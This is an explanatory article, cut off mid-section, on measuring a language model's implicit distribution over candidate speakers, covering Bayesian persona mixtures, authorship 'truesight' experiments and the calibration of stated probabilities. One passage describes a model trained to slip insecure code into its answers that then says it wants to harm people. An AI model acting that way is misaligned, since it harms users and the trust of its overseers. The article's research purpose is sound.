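# Measuring a language model's implicit distribution over candidate speakers and characters

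## What does it mean for a language model to have a distribution over speakers?

A language model's distribution over speakers is a set of probabilities for who might be writing or talking in the text the model is continuing, such as a journalist, a teenager, or a detective in a novel. Several theories hold that this distribution arises from training, without anyone programming it in, because the training text comes from an enormous number of authors, and a model that predicts such text well has to behave as if it had worked out whose text it is continuing. Researchers mainly try to measure the distribution by asking the model, comparing the probabilities it gives a text under different supposed authors, generating many continuations and counting the characters who appear, or reading the model's internal activations with a classifier.

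*Persona* here means any speaker, author or character, real or fictional, whose traits would explain how a text reads and how it continues.

### Why prediction rewards identifying the author

Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from this conditional probability distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model to lower its *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. Authors matter to this prediction, even though the log-loss has no term for them, because two authors who have written the same opening words will often continue differently.

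The clearest demonstration is a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which imagines an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each with ten propositions and no mention of the author's type, and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the new articles he sampled from the network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. If the network had ignored authorship and drawn every proposition from the encyclopedia as a whole, nearly all of its articles would have mixed the two sets.

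A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. The 2% error may not reflect a flaw in the network, because an O-type author occasionally starts with five propositions from the same set. If the sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, this happens in one of every 16 O-type articles. Even an ideal predictor would misidentify the author's type in those articles, so the highest possible accuracy is 97.9%.

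### The mixture formula

Write *k* for a persona. The forecast of the next token is then an average of the personas' separate forecasts, weighted by how probable each persona is in view of the text so far:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, k)$$

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

$$p(k \mid \text{text}) \propto p(k)\; p(\text{text} \mid k)$$

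Suppose that only two people ever send messages, a lawyer and a teenager, and that a message begins "I shall be late".

| | Lawyer | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood of "I shall be late" | 0.0012 | 0.0001 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.000300 | 0.000075 |
| Posterior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability that "owing" comes next | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The *prior* is the probability of each persona before anyone sees the text. Here the teenager sends three out of four messages, so the teenager's prior is 0.75. The *likelihood* is the probability that a given persona would produce the observed words. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each persona after the text. The *posterior predictive* is the forecast, here 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05, or a 25% chance of "owing".

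Each new token changes the weights on the speakers. If the next word is "cuz", which the lawyer writes 1% of the time at this point and the teenager 40%, the lawyer's posterior probability falls from 80% to 9%.

A model that stuck to the prior weights would give "owing" a probability of about 11%, but the word follows this opening in 25% of messages. Log-loss is lowest when forecasts match frequencies, so training raises the model's probability toward 25%. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) states the general result: if the source of each training sequence is drawn at random from a prior, the posterior predictive minimizes log-loss at every position. Only an idealized model, with unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimization, matches the posterior predictive exactly. A real network approximates it, and the evidence the paper cites for this comes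 from synthetic tasks, such as linear regression from examples in the prompt, which are quite different from human-written web text.

The formula is true of text by the law of total probability, as long as the personas cover every source, but it is a hypothesis about a trained network.

### Where the idea comes from

Xie, Liang and colleagues used an early version of this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, when GPT-3 is shown "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", it gives its highest probability to "Polish". Their explanation uses the mixture formula with a hidden "concept" in place of the persona. A concept is a property of a whole document, such as the way short biographies move from name to nationality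 to occupation. They proved that, as the examples accumulate, the prediction converges to the one the right concept would give, provided that concept differs enough from the others.

The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on a small synthetic dataset, where larger models learned better from their prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss. Their theory doesn't account for this difference. The result is a reason not to infer Bayesian behavior from a low loss alone.

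Andreas treated the hidden variable as an author with beliefs, desires and intentions. Also in 2022, the writer known as Janus described language models as simulators and the characters in their output as simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought this view into the academic literature in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. On their account, a chatbot maintains a "superposition", or distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, and never commits to a single one, much as a player of 20 questions could answer consistently without having picked an object. They take no position on whether anything inside the model represents these characters.

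The version most discussed in 2026 comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which three Anthropic researchers set out to name the idea and collect the evidence for it, without claiming that it was new. This version relies on a distinction between two stages of training. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. This model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it a transcript of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets it write the Assistant's next turn. *Post-training* then adjusts the model to make those turns more helpful, accurate and so on. The result is a *post-trained model*, and *the Assistant* is its default character.

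In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pre-training teaches a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, so hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's response gain weight and the others lose it. The result is a posterior over Assistant personas, which the current conversation conditions further. This would explain why training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can make it say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. Someone who plants vulnerabilities is more likely than most to be malicious, so hypotheses in which the Assistant is malicious gain weight.

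It is unsettled how literally to take this. The strictest reading treats post-training as only Bayesian conditioning of a text predictor, which Marks and colleagues find somewhat too strong, as one of their experiments illustrates. They wrote a user message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it prefers if a coin came up heads and a task it disprefers if tails, stopped just before the result, and let the model continue the user's turn. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. A neutral forecaster of human messages would presumably give the two roughly equal probability, and the base model showed no such tilt. A post-trained model's probabilities can therefore partly reflect the Assistant's preferences even when someone else is speaking, which makes it harder to treat them as a clean posterior predictive. In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic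 is also less confident that the account is complete, or that it will hold up as post-training grows.

### Four quantities under one name

Two researchers can each report "the model's distribution over speakers" and have measured different things.

One candidate is the *correct posterior*, the result of Bayes' rule with the true prior and the true likelihoods. It depends on a body of text and a list of personas, not on any trained model. In the example it is 80% to 20%. Anyone can compute it for Andreas's encyclopedia, because the process that generated the articles is known. For real text that process is unknown, and *likelihood scoring* is the readout meant to estimate the correct posterior. (A *readout* is any procedure that turns a model's outputs or activations into a number for each persona.) The experimenter tells the model that the lawyer wrote the message, records the log-probability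 it gives the words, does the same for the teenager, and combines the two figures with a prior. This method uses the model's likelihoods in place of the true ones, so the result will be wrong if the model's version of the lawyer is a caricature.

The *implicit weights* are the values of p(k | text) that make the formula reproduce the model's actual predictions. They needn't equal the correct posterior, since a model may start from a skewed prior or update too little on the text. *Continuation sampling* is meant to estimate them by generating many continuations of the same text and counting which personas appear. However, the weights have no definite value until someone specifies what each persona would say. For example, a 25% chance of "owing" fits the 80-20 mixture of lawyer and teenager and a single, slightly stiff writer who uses the word a quarter of the time equally well, and it takes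 more than one word of continuation to distinguish them. Implicit weights also don't imply that the model has a mechanism for storing them. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on learning persona policies, divides a model's behavior into selecting a persona state and realizing that state in text, and describes the division as functional, without requiring the two to be separate modules.

A *represented quantity* would be something in the model's activations that rises and falls with the probability of a persona. Researchers look for such quantities with *linear probes*, which are classifiers or regressions trained on those activations. Andreas's 98% is a result of this kind. He also showed that the network uses the information, because when he set its initial state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type. But his classifier returned a type of author, and a network could encode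 its best guess without encoding the probability that the guess is right. Findings about character traits have a similar limitation. Marks and colleagues review work that located directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy, and strengthening the activation along that direction makes a model more sycophantic. A middling value might mean a mildly sycophantic speaker, or an even chance of a very sycophantic one.

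The last measure is the *stated answer*, which is what the model outputs when asked who is speaking. The experimenter can use either a *verbalized probability*, which the model writes out as a number, or a *label probability*, which the model assigns to the token naming an answer. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) uses label probabilities. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was asked whether it had written a given text, it assigned "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for text it had written, and a similar probability for summaries written by its base model. The answer is itself text spoken by some persona, normally the Assistant. The experiment put the question to the model in the role of 23 different personas, and the answers depended on both the persona judging and the author of the text. This fits Andreas's argument that a model trained on authors who contradict one another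 has no beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in context. On that view, asking the model who is speaking elicits one character's opinion about another.

### The candidate set

All of these numbers are shares of a total, and the total depends on the *candidate set*, the list of personas that a measurement divides probability among. The experimenter has to choose this list because nothing in a language model supplies it.

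Part of choosing the list is deciding which speaker it is about. Marks and colleagues quote a short story, continued by a base model, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, a model needs some account of Linda, David, and the story's implied author. A distribution over authors differs from a distribution over the characters who might speak next, and a vague question about "the speaker" could refer to either. In a chat, the possible speakers also include the user and whoever wrote any document the user pasted in.

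The posterior can also depend on how finely the candidate speakers are divided. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), on choosing which questions to put to a new user, works with a finite dictionary of personas. That makes the posterior easy to calculate, and the paper describes this as a reasonable model of a new user if the dictionary is "sufficiently representative". *R$^2$A* has a continuous persona state, so somebody has to mark off regions to get a list of candidates. Dividing more finely is harmless as long as the prior is divided too. If the teenager is split into three teenagers with a prior of 0.25 each, together they still get 20%. But many experimenters would be tempted to give every name on the list the same prior, and then the number of names affects the result. With one lawyer and one teenager at equal priors, the lawyer's posterior is 12/13, or 92%. With one lawyer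 and three teenagers who write alike, it falls to 12/15, or 80%, even though the text and the model are the same.

It is harder to decide whether "an encyclopedia article" belongs on the list. Knowing the format changes the prediction a great deal, so for prediction it is as good a hidden variable as any person, and the hidden concepts of Xie and colleagues are much closer to formats than to people. But training data also contain text with no intention behind it, such as the automated output Andreas mentions, and it would be odd to call the source of an hourly weather reading a persona. An encyclopedia article is a borderline case because its implied author has recognizable traits, such as neutrality and an impersonal tone, but is no particular person. It seems best to leave formats out of the definition but include them in the experiment. If the list contains only people, evidence for the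 format will count toward whichever person writes most like it, and an impersonal paragraph about beetles will look like strong evidence for an entomologist who writes formally. Comparing candidates who are all supposed to be writing in the same format avoids most of this problem.

Leaving out a candidate causes the largest error. Suppose that one message in ten comes from a historical novelist who is trying out dialogue, and that the lawyer and the teenager send the rest in the same proportion as before. If the novelist writes "I shall be late" 50 times in 10,000, the correct posterior is about 60% for the novelist, 32% for the lawyer and 8% for the teenager. A measurement that includes only the lawyer and the teenager still gives 80% and 20%, which is the right ratio between them but far too high a probability for the lawyer.

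Longer texts make this worse. Xie and colleagues have to assume that the true concept is among those the model considers, which statisticians call *well-specification*. Without it, the posterior still tends to concentrate on the candidate that fits least badly. If neither persona wrote a 200-token text but one of them fits it better by an average of 0.1 in log-probability per token, the odds favor that persona by about 485 million to one. A near-certain posterior over a closed list is therefore weak evidence that the list includes the true author.

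Comparing a text's probability with and without a named author can partly check whether the list of candidates is complete. Under the mixture formula, the probability with no author named is an average of the probabilities under the various personas, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If it is higher than the probability under every candidate on the list, then either somebody is missing or the prompts that name the candidates are distorting the scores. Passing the check doesn't show that the list is complete. In the example with the novelist, "I shall be late" has an overall probability of 8.4 in 10,000 and a probability of 12 in 10,000 under the lawyer, so it passes even though the likeliest writer isn't on the list.

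## What does a model say when asked who is writing?

The most direct way to measure the distribution is to show the model a text and ask who wrote it. Besides a verbalized probability or a label probability, an experimenter can record an *answer frequency* by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

### One question, three numbers

The three numbers can differ even when the model is doing nothing wrong. In the example of the lawyer and the teenager, suppose a model has the correct posterior for "I shall be late", 80% lawyer and 20% teenager. If its training rewarded correct answers, its best policy is to name the lawyer every time, which is right 80% of the time. Naming the lawyer in 80% of runs and the teenager in the other 20% would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So the label probability of "lawyer" and its frequency could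 both be close to 100%, while the model writes "80%" when someone asks for a number.

Sampling settings can make a label's frequency across runs differ from its probability. Most programs have a *temperature* setting, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. If "lawyer" has a probability of 80%, it appears in about 80% of runs at temperature 1, 94% at temperature 0.5, and all runs at temperature 0.

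Written reasoning separates them further. If *r* stands for a chain of reasoning that the model writes before it answers, then

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_r p(r \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}, r)$$

By the end of a chain of thought, the model has usually settled on one name, so the label probability is then close to 0 or 1. If 80% of chains settle on the lawyer, we can estimate that figure only by sampling many chains and counting their answers.

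A user gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, a recent comment of his own and asked for a probability distribution over his identity. The model's top guess was correct, but its stated probability that the author was somebody else was more than half. A score that counts only correct names would record a success and omit this uncertainty.

### Attributes of a writer

An early experiment used label probabilities for attributes of the author instead of names. In 2024, researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, gave GPT-3.5-turbo essays that users of the dating site OkCupid had written in 2012. The essays averaged 300 words. For each attribute, the researchers asked a question, such as whether the author was male or female, told the model to reply with one of the given words, and read the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. They excluded profiles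 containing words that revealed the author's gender, and used 300 profiles in most runs.

They scored the answers with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what was true (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. With two labels, giving the correct one 90% scores 0.02, giving it 50% scores 0.5, and giving it 10% scores 1.62. The baseline gives every author the same probabilities, equal to each label's share of the dataset.

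| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (30 and under, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

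In the age row, GPT-3.5 picked the right age group more often than the baseline did but got a worse Brier score, because it was too confident when it was wrong. This is a failure of *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predictions turn out true. The researchers then fitted a curve to convert the model's probabilities into ones that match the observed frequencies. This lowered the age score to 0.31 and barely changed the accuracy, so the label probabilities did contain information about age but were on the wrong scale.

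On sexuality, the model was right about 67% of these authors, while answering "straight" every time would have been right about 93%. At most 7 points of its errors can come from authors who weren't straight, so it must have mislabeled straight authors in at least 26% of all profiles. In terms of Bayes' rule, it behaved as if it used the likelihoods without the prior. The wording may have encouraged this, since a question that offers "straight, bisexual, or gay" seems to present the three as equally likely.

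GPT-3.5 may have seen some of these essays in training. When the researchers tested it on student essays published too recently for that, its accuracy on gender fell from 90% to 80%. But student essays on set topics also reveal less about their authors than dating profiles do, which could explain the whole drop. The model is now several generations old, so its accuracy is only of historical interest, but the distinction between having information about an author and giving a sensible numerical estimate still applies.

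### Naming a person from a few sentences

By 2026, people testing models had moved from asking about an author's attributes to asking for the author's name. They use the term *truesight* for the ability to infer things about an author that the text doesn't state, including who the author is.

In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi reports the best-documented individual case. He is a Finnish researcher who has published on deception in language models and posts on the forum LessWrong. He switched off memory and the model's native reasoning mode, and left the system prompt empty. He told the model that he was testing whether language models could identify him from his writing, asked it to reason before answering, and gave it two messages he had sent to friends, translated from Finnish. In one, he wondered how much of the task was reasoning and how much was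 "black truesight-magia". In the other, he mentioned a list of about 20 Finns.

In 30 runs, the model answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once, and "Kaj Sotala", another Finnish writer on LessWrong, 17 times.

Twelve out of 30 is 40%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 58%, so the data don't establish that the model favors Sotala. If it were equally likely to give either name, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12 would occur 46% of the time. The interval covers only random variation between repeated runs on one prompt. When Järviniemi used only the first message, in the original Finnish, Sotala's count rose to 23 out of 30, and Järviniemi's own name, in either form, came up four times.

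The answer "Oliver Järviniemi" has the right surname, which is rare, but replaces "Olli" with a more common first name. A model writes a name from left to right, so the probability of a full name is the probability of the first name multiplied by the probability of the surname given that first name. If the model gives "Olli" a low probability, it can fail to name Järviniemi in most runs, however well the rest of the evidence fits him. In 14 of the 30 runs, the model also considered Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure on LessWrong, and immediately rejected him as not Finnish. Järviniemi thinks this suggests that the model recognizes him more strongly than the raw count indicates but has trouble producing his first name. That seems plausible, though the evidence is one answer with the wrong first name and several mentions of Habryka, who is well known enough to come up anyway. If Järviniemi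 is right, how often a model gives a name depends on how easily it can produce that name as well as how probable it finds the person.

A multiple-choice question would avoid the spelling problem, since the model would only have to recognize the name. Järviniemi reports in his second message that Claude could trivially pick the author from his list of Finns. But a list also narrows the candidates, so a better score could come from having fewer names to choose from or from not having to spell the name.

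His other tests help show whether the model uses style or subject matter. He gave it 500 words he had written on the philosophy of science and cut sentences from the end until it stopped naming him. Removing one sentence, a convoluted remark about his own anxieties, reduced the number of times it named him from 6 out of 12 to 0 out of 12. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. However, he was looking for the point where the count fell sharply, which makes finding one less surprising. The sentence contains little biographical information, so Järviniemi concludes that the model relies partly on style.

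Biographical clues also affect the answer. Rauno Arike, an Estonian alignment researcher, tried the same prompt with pairs of messages, running each pair ten times. The second message, which showed an interest in technical alignment, was always the same. With two of the first messages, the model mostly named Kaarel Hänni, another Estonian (8 and 7 runs out of 10). With a first message that mentioned MATS, it named Arike 7 times. When Arike changed that message's reference from Estonia to Finland, the model named him five times and Järviniemi five times. A posterior should shift in roughly this way when the nationality changes, and the model could do this without any sensitivity to style.

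### Piper's test, and attempts to repeat it

The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes the case that made the subject popular. The journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy into several models and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7 named her, while ChatGPT guessed the political writer Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. She had memory and personal information switched off, and she got the same result through the API, as did a friend on his own computer. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel.

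FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) describes a similar experience that the columnist Megan McArdle had. Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to name her, and fewer words of a eulogy. Neither writer gives counts over repeated runs, so these cases show that the model can name an author from a writing sample but provide little evidence of how likely it is to do so.

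People who tried to repeat this got mixed results. A reader of The Argument pasted in Piper's text and kept getting Alexander and Yglesias as answers, then noticed that most of the guesses were names from a list of writers in the reader's own account preferences, which the model could see. After the reader deleted the list, the answer was repeatedly Piper. Another user tested his own writing and counted four successes and four failures. He thought the successes came from recognizable topics.

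A commenter on Piper's article raised a subtler objection. Piper has often asked chatbots to identify her drafts, and descriptions of her doing so may be in the training data. A model asked who wrote an essay might therefore guess Piper first. The same worry applies to Järviniemi's prompt, which begins by announcing an experiment on identifying its author. Few people run such experiments, and many of them post on LessWrong. The question itself is then evidence about the author, and the answer is a posterior given both the text and the fact that someone is asking.

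Piper's tests on friends give mixed evidence for the commenter's theory. For a friend with little public writing, Claude guessed Piper and another member of the same Discord channel, which fits the theory. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends, which fits better with a shared style in a social circle. To settle the question, someone would have to use one neutral prompt on writing by many authors who don't test chatbots as a hobby.

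### A larger test on newer models

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked models to name the author of a text. They collected 18,677 texts that were either never public or too recent to be in the models' training data. The prompt asked for the author's full name, a list of observations, and a confidence between 0 and 1, and it told the model to answer even when unsure. The model had no list of candidates and no web access.

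The largest set consisted of 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. These scores allow for abbreviated first names and for missing or added middle names. Under exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.1%, so about one in ten of the names counted as correct differed from the reviewer's recorded name in one of these ways.

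A random guess among 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models had no such list. The result removes most doubt that the phenomenon is real. The commenter's theory also seems to explain only a small part of it, since the prompt doesn't imply that the person asking is the author.

The confidence figures are the closest thing available to a calibration test for the probabilities a model states about who wrote a text. On the public texts (Reddit comments, short stories, journal reviews and papers), Fable 5.2 gave an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. A quarter of its answers had a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. The other three quarters were right only about 7% of the time. The model is therefore good at distinguishing its sound guesses from its poor ones, but its stated confidence is too low. Average confidence in the top quarter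 could have been at most about 68%, even if every other answer had a confidence of zero, and that is well below the 87% that were right.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, was overconfident. It had the highest average confidence of the five models and the lowest accuracy. In 5.1% of all its answers, it named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5.2. Models asked in the same way can be overconfident or underconfident, so each model's calibration needs to be checked separately.

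The confidence also covers only one name, so when Fable 5.2 gives 17% to one person, the record doesn't show how the other 83% is distributed.

### What comes between the text and the answer

A stated answer about an author passes through several stages that have nothing to do with the author.

In a chat, the Assistant answers the question. With a base model, an experimenter can instead put "Posted by" after the text and read the probabilities of the names that might follow. In an early informal test of this kind of ability, Janus reported that the base version of GPT-4 identified the blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. A post-trained model's answer also depends on what the Assistant is supposed to be able and willing to do, and it may depend on which character is answering, as it did in the experiment with 23 personas.

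Training to decline is the most visible effect of this. Piper needed a firmer prompt before Claude would name the author of a student's application essay. Users who repeated the tests on Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, got many more refusals. One of them used prompts close to those that had worked on Opus 4.7, and the model never identified him, even when it did guess. Some users thought the model still had the ability but that it was being suppressed, and pointed to reasoning in which the model came close to the right profession and then stopped. Others noted that Opus 4.8 was also worse on some unrelated benchmarks, or suspected that training against made-up answers had gone too far. Refusal counts can't distinguish these explanations. With the prompt that Desai and colleagues used, refusals were rare even in later models.

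*Truesight*, a proposal for a then-unbuilt benchmark, recommends forced-choice questions, or the log-probabilities of a fixed set of options, to get around the gap between what a model can infer and what it will state. This should help when a model would otherwise decline to speculate, but it can't undo training that changed the probabilities of the options themselves. Dropping refusals can also bias the results. If a model declines more often when its most likely candidate is a private individual, the remaining answers will overstate the share of public figures among its top candidates.

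Models identify familiar authors more often than unfamiliar ones. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only each author's name and asked how well it knew them. It then identified the writers of 92% of the stories by authors it said it knew well, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it said it didn't know. Wrong answers tend to be better-known authors with a similar style. Models name famous writers even when the text contains no evidence of who wrote it. Opus 4.7 most often guessed Scott Alexander when given one bland sentence.

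The same thing happened when Desai and colleagues asked which AI company's model had written a text. Three of the detectors were right at least 97% of the time on texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but they often attributed other companies' texts to Claude. In most of those cases they cited few of the traits they used to recognize real Claude texts, so they appear to have defaulted to a familiar name.

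Favoring prolific authors is a sensible prior when the text comes from the same source as the training data, because those authors wrote more of the training text. But text that a stranger pastes into a chat comes from a different population, in which most people have published very little.

Reasoning affects the result mainly by helping the model recall a name. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its accuracy from 88% to 89% on comments from Reddit users it rated very familiar, and from 8% to 38% on comments from users it rated a little familiar. The text and the model were the same at both settings, so anyone who reports "the model's probability" for an obscure author has to report the effort setting too.

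The reasons a model gives are much less useful than its answers. ChatGPT claimed to have recognized Piper's teenage essay as the work of someone who would grow up to explain policy, which is absurd. Desai and colleagues offer better evidence from the related task of telling human text from AI text. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. Yet the dates had almost no effect on its verdicts. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed on either of the two things it judged, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

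Finally, the question limits the possible answers. The authorship prompt asked for a human author, which excluded the right answer for texts that were probably AI-generated, and the models did badly on those texts. *Truesight* suggests varying the prompt template, the order of the options, the length of the text and the type of output, and reporting how much the results change. Järviniemi's use of two languages and Arike's swap of one country for another are small versions of this test, and the results changed a lot.

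### Do the stated probabilities fit together?

Calibration compares probabilities with the truth. Probabilities are *coherent* if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Coherent probabilities for several candidate authors can't add up to more than 100%, and "a lawyer from Ohio" can't be more probable than "a lawyer". Coherence matters here because a distribution over speakers is a set of probabilities, and most of the tests above recorded only one of them.

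The recent systematic work shows how models handle stated probabilities in general, using everyday situations, probability puzzles, and the meanings of words. Whether they handle probabilities about authorship any differently remains untested.

Asking a model to express probabilities in words adds another source of error. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but rated "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. Their averages for "probable" and "improbable" added up to about 91% rather than 100%. In a second test, each model converted a number into a word and later converted the word back. A few models did no better than chance. An experimenter who asks "How likely is it that Piper wrote this?" should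 therefore ask for a numerical answer.

Digits have a different weakness: they cluster near the ends of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier work in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, and the confidences for several rival answers often added up to more than 100%. Jhang also gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, then in other calls added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 configurations, the answers moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. The dataset records only the correct direction, so nobody can tell whether these shifts were too large or too small.

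Jhang asked for a single probability in half of the questions. In the other half, Jhang asked for five weighted estimates of the same probability and averaged them. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. It also often made the model less responsive to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points.

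Extreme answers make it hard to see how a model updates as it reads a text. If it already gives an author 100% after the first paragraph, more evidence for that author in the second can't raise the number. But extreme answers about authorship are often correct, because the evidence in a few hundred tokens can justify enormous odds, so getting fewer of them isn't necessarily an improvement.

Testing whether several estimates improve accuracy requires questions with known answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used such questions, including word problems with a correct posterior under Bayes' rule. On those problems, asking for weights alongside the five estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Once the model had produced the weights, using them in the average instead of ignoring them changed the error by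 only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from asking for the weights rather than from applying them. Prompts that had the model work through a short calculation did much better and came close to the lowest possible error.

Results on other tasks were mixed. When Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, the five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's error by more than 10 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. In a recorded example about a birdwatcher who might be a truck driver, the direct answer was 2%, close to the 1.925% average of the five weighted estimates.

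That experiment also tested the rule about lawyers from Ohio, using other examples. It asked about a broad statement and a narrower one, either in separate calls or in the same call. In four configurations, separate calls raised the probability of the narrower statement, relative to the broader one, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. This is a reason to ask about all the candidate speakers in one question instead of asking about each separately.

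A distribution over five speakers requires a probability for each of them, which five estimates of one probability don't provide. The closest match in Jhang's work is a test with three options that covered every possibility. Having the model give all three numbers together, then rescaling them to add up to 100%, reduced the numerical error somewhat, with no confirmed gain in choosing the right option.

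The only test of authorship itself is an informal trial. A LessWrong writer asked Opus 4.7 for the five likeliest authors of each of five of his recent posts. It put him first every time. The other names were nearly all members of the same online community, and many of them write quite differently from him. He suspected that the model had recognized him from the text and then listed people associated with him, without considering whether they might have written the posts.

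## How are candidate speakers scored by the probability they give a text?

Likelihood scoring compares the text with the way each persona in the candidate set writes. A model that lists five likely authors may not have made this comparison. With likelihood scoring, the model doesn't have to name anyone, so it can't refuse to, and a hard-to-spell name doesn't lower a candidate's score.

### The calculation

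For one text and a list of candidates, the steps are:

1. Put a description of the first candidate before the text, such as "The following message was written by a lawyer."
2. Run the model over the whole sequence and record the log-probability of each token of the text, given the description and the tokens before it. Ignore the tokens of the description itself.
3. Add up these log-probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the sum is the logarithm of the candidate's likelihood.
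4. Add the logarithm of the candidate's prior.
5. Do the same for the other candidates, exponentiate the results, and divide each by their total.

If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the text and $d_k$ is the description of candidate *k*, the result is

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k)\,\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid d_k, x_{<t})\right)}{\sum_j p(j)\,\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid d_j, x_{<t})\right)}$$

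This example has three candidates and a text of 40 tokens. The last row uses a common variation on the method, which the next part explains.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Log-likelihood | −120 | −118 | −121 |
| Likelihood relative to B's | 0.135 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Prior × relative likelihood | 0.081 | 0.300 | 0.005 |
| Posterior | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Result if the log-likelihoods are averaged over tokens | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

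The likelihoods are tiny (B's is about 6 × 10⁻⁵²), but only their ratios matter. B's log-likelihood is 2 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) higher than A's, so the text is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under B as under A. That outweighs A's two-to-one advantage in the prior.

Because only ratios matter, anything that raises a text's probability by the same factor under every candidate cancels out. This helps because some texts are easy to predict no matter who is supposed to be writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct predicted each next word of famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence with high confidence, but assigned almost no probability to having written them.

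The method requires the log-probabilities a model assigns to text it didn't write, which a chat window doesn't provide. The experiments below therefore use models that researchers can run themselves.

### Averaging over tokens

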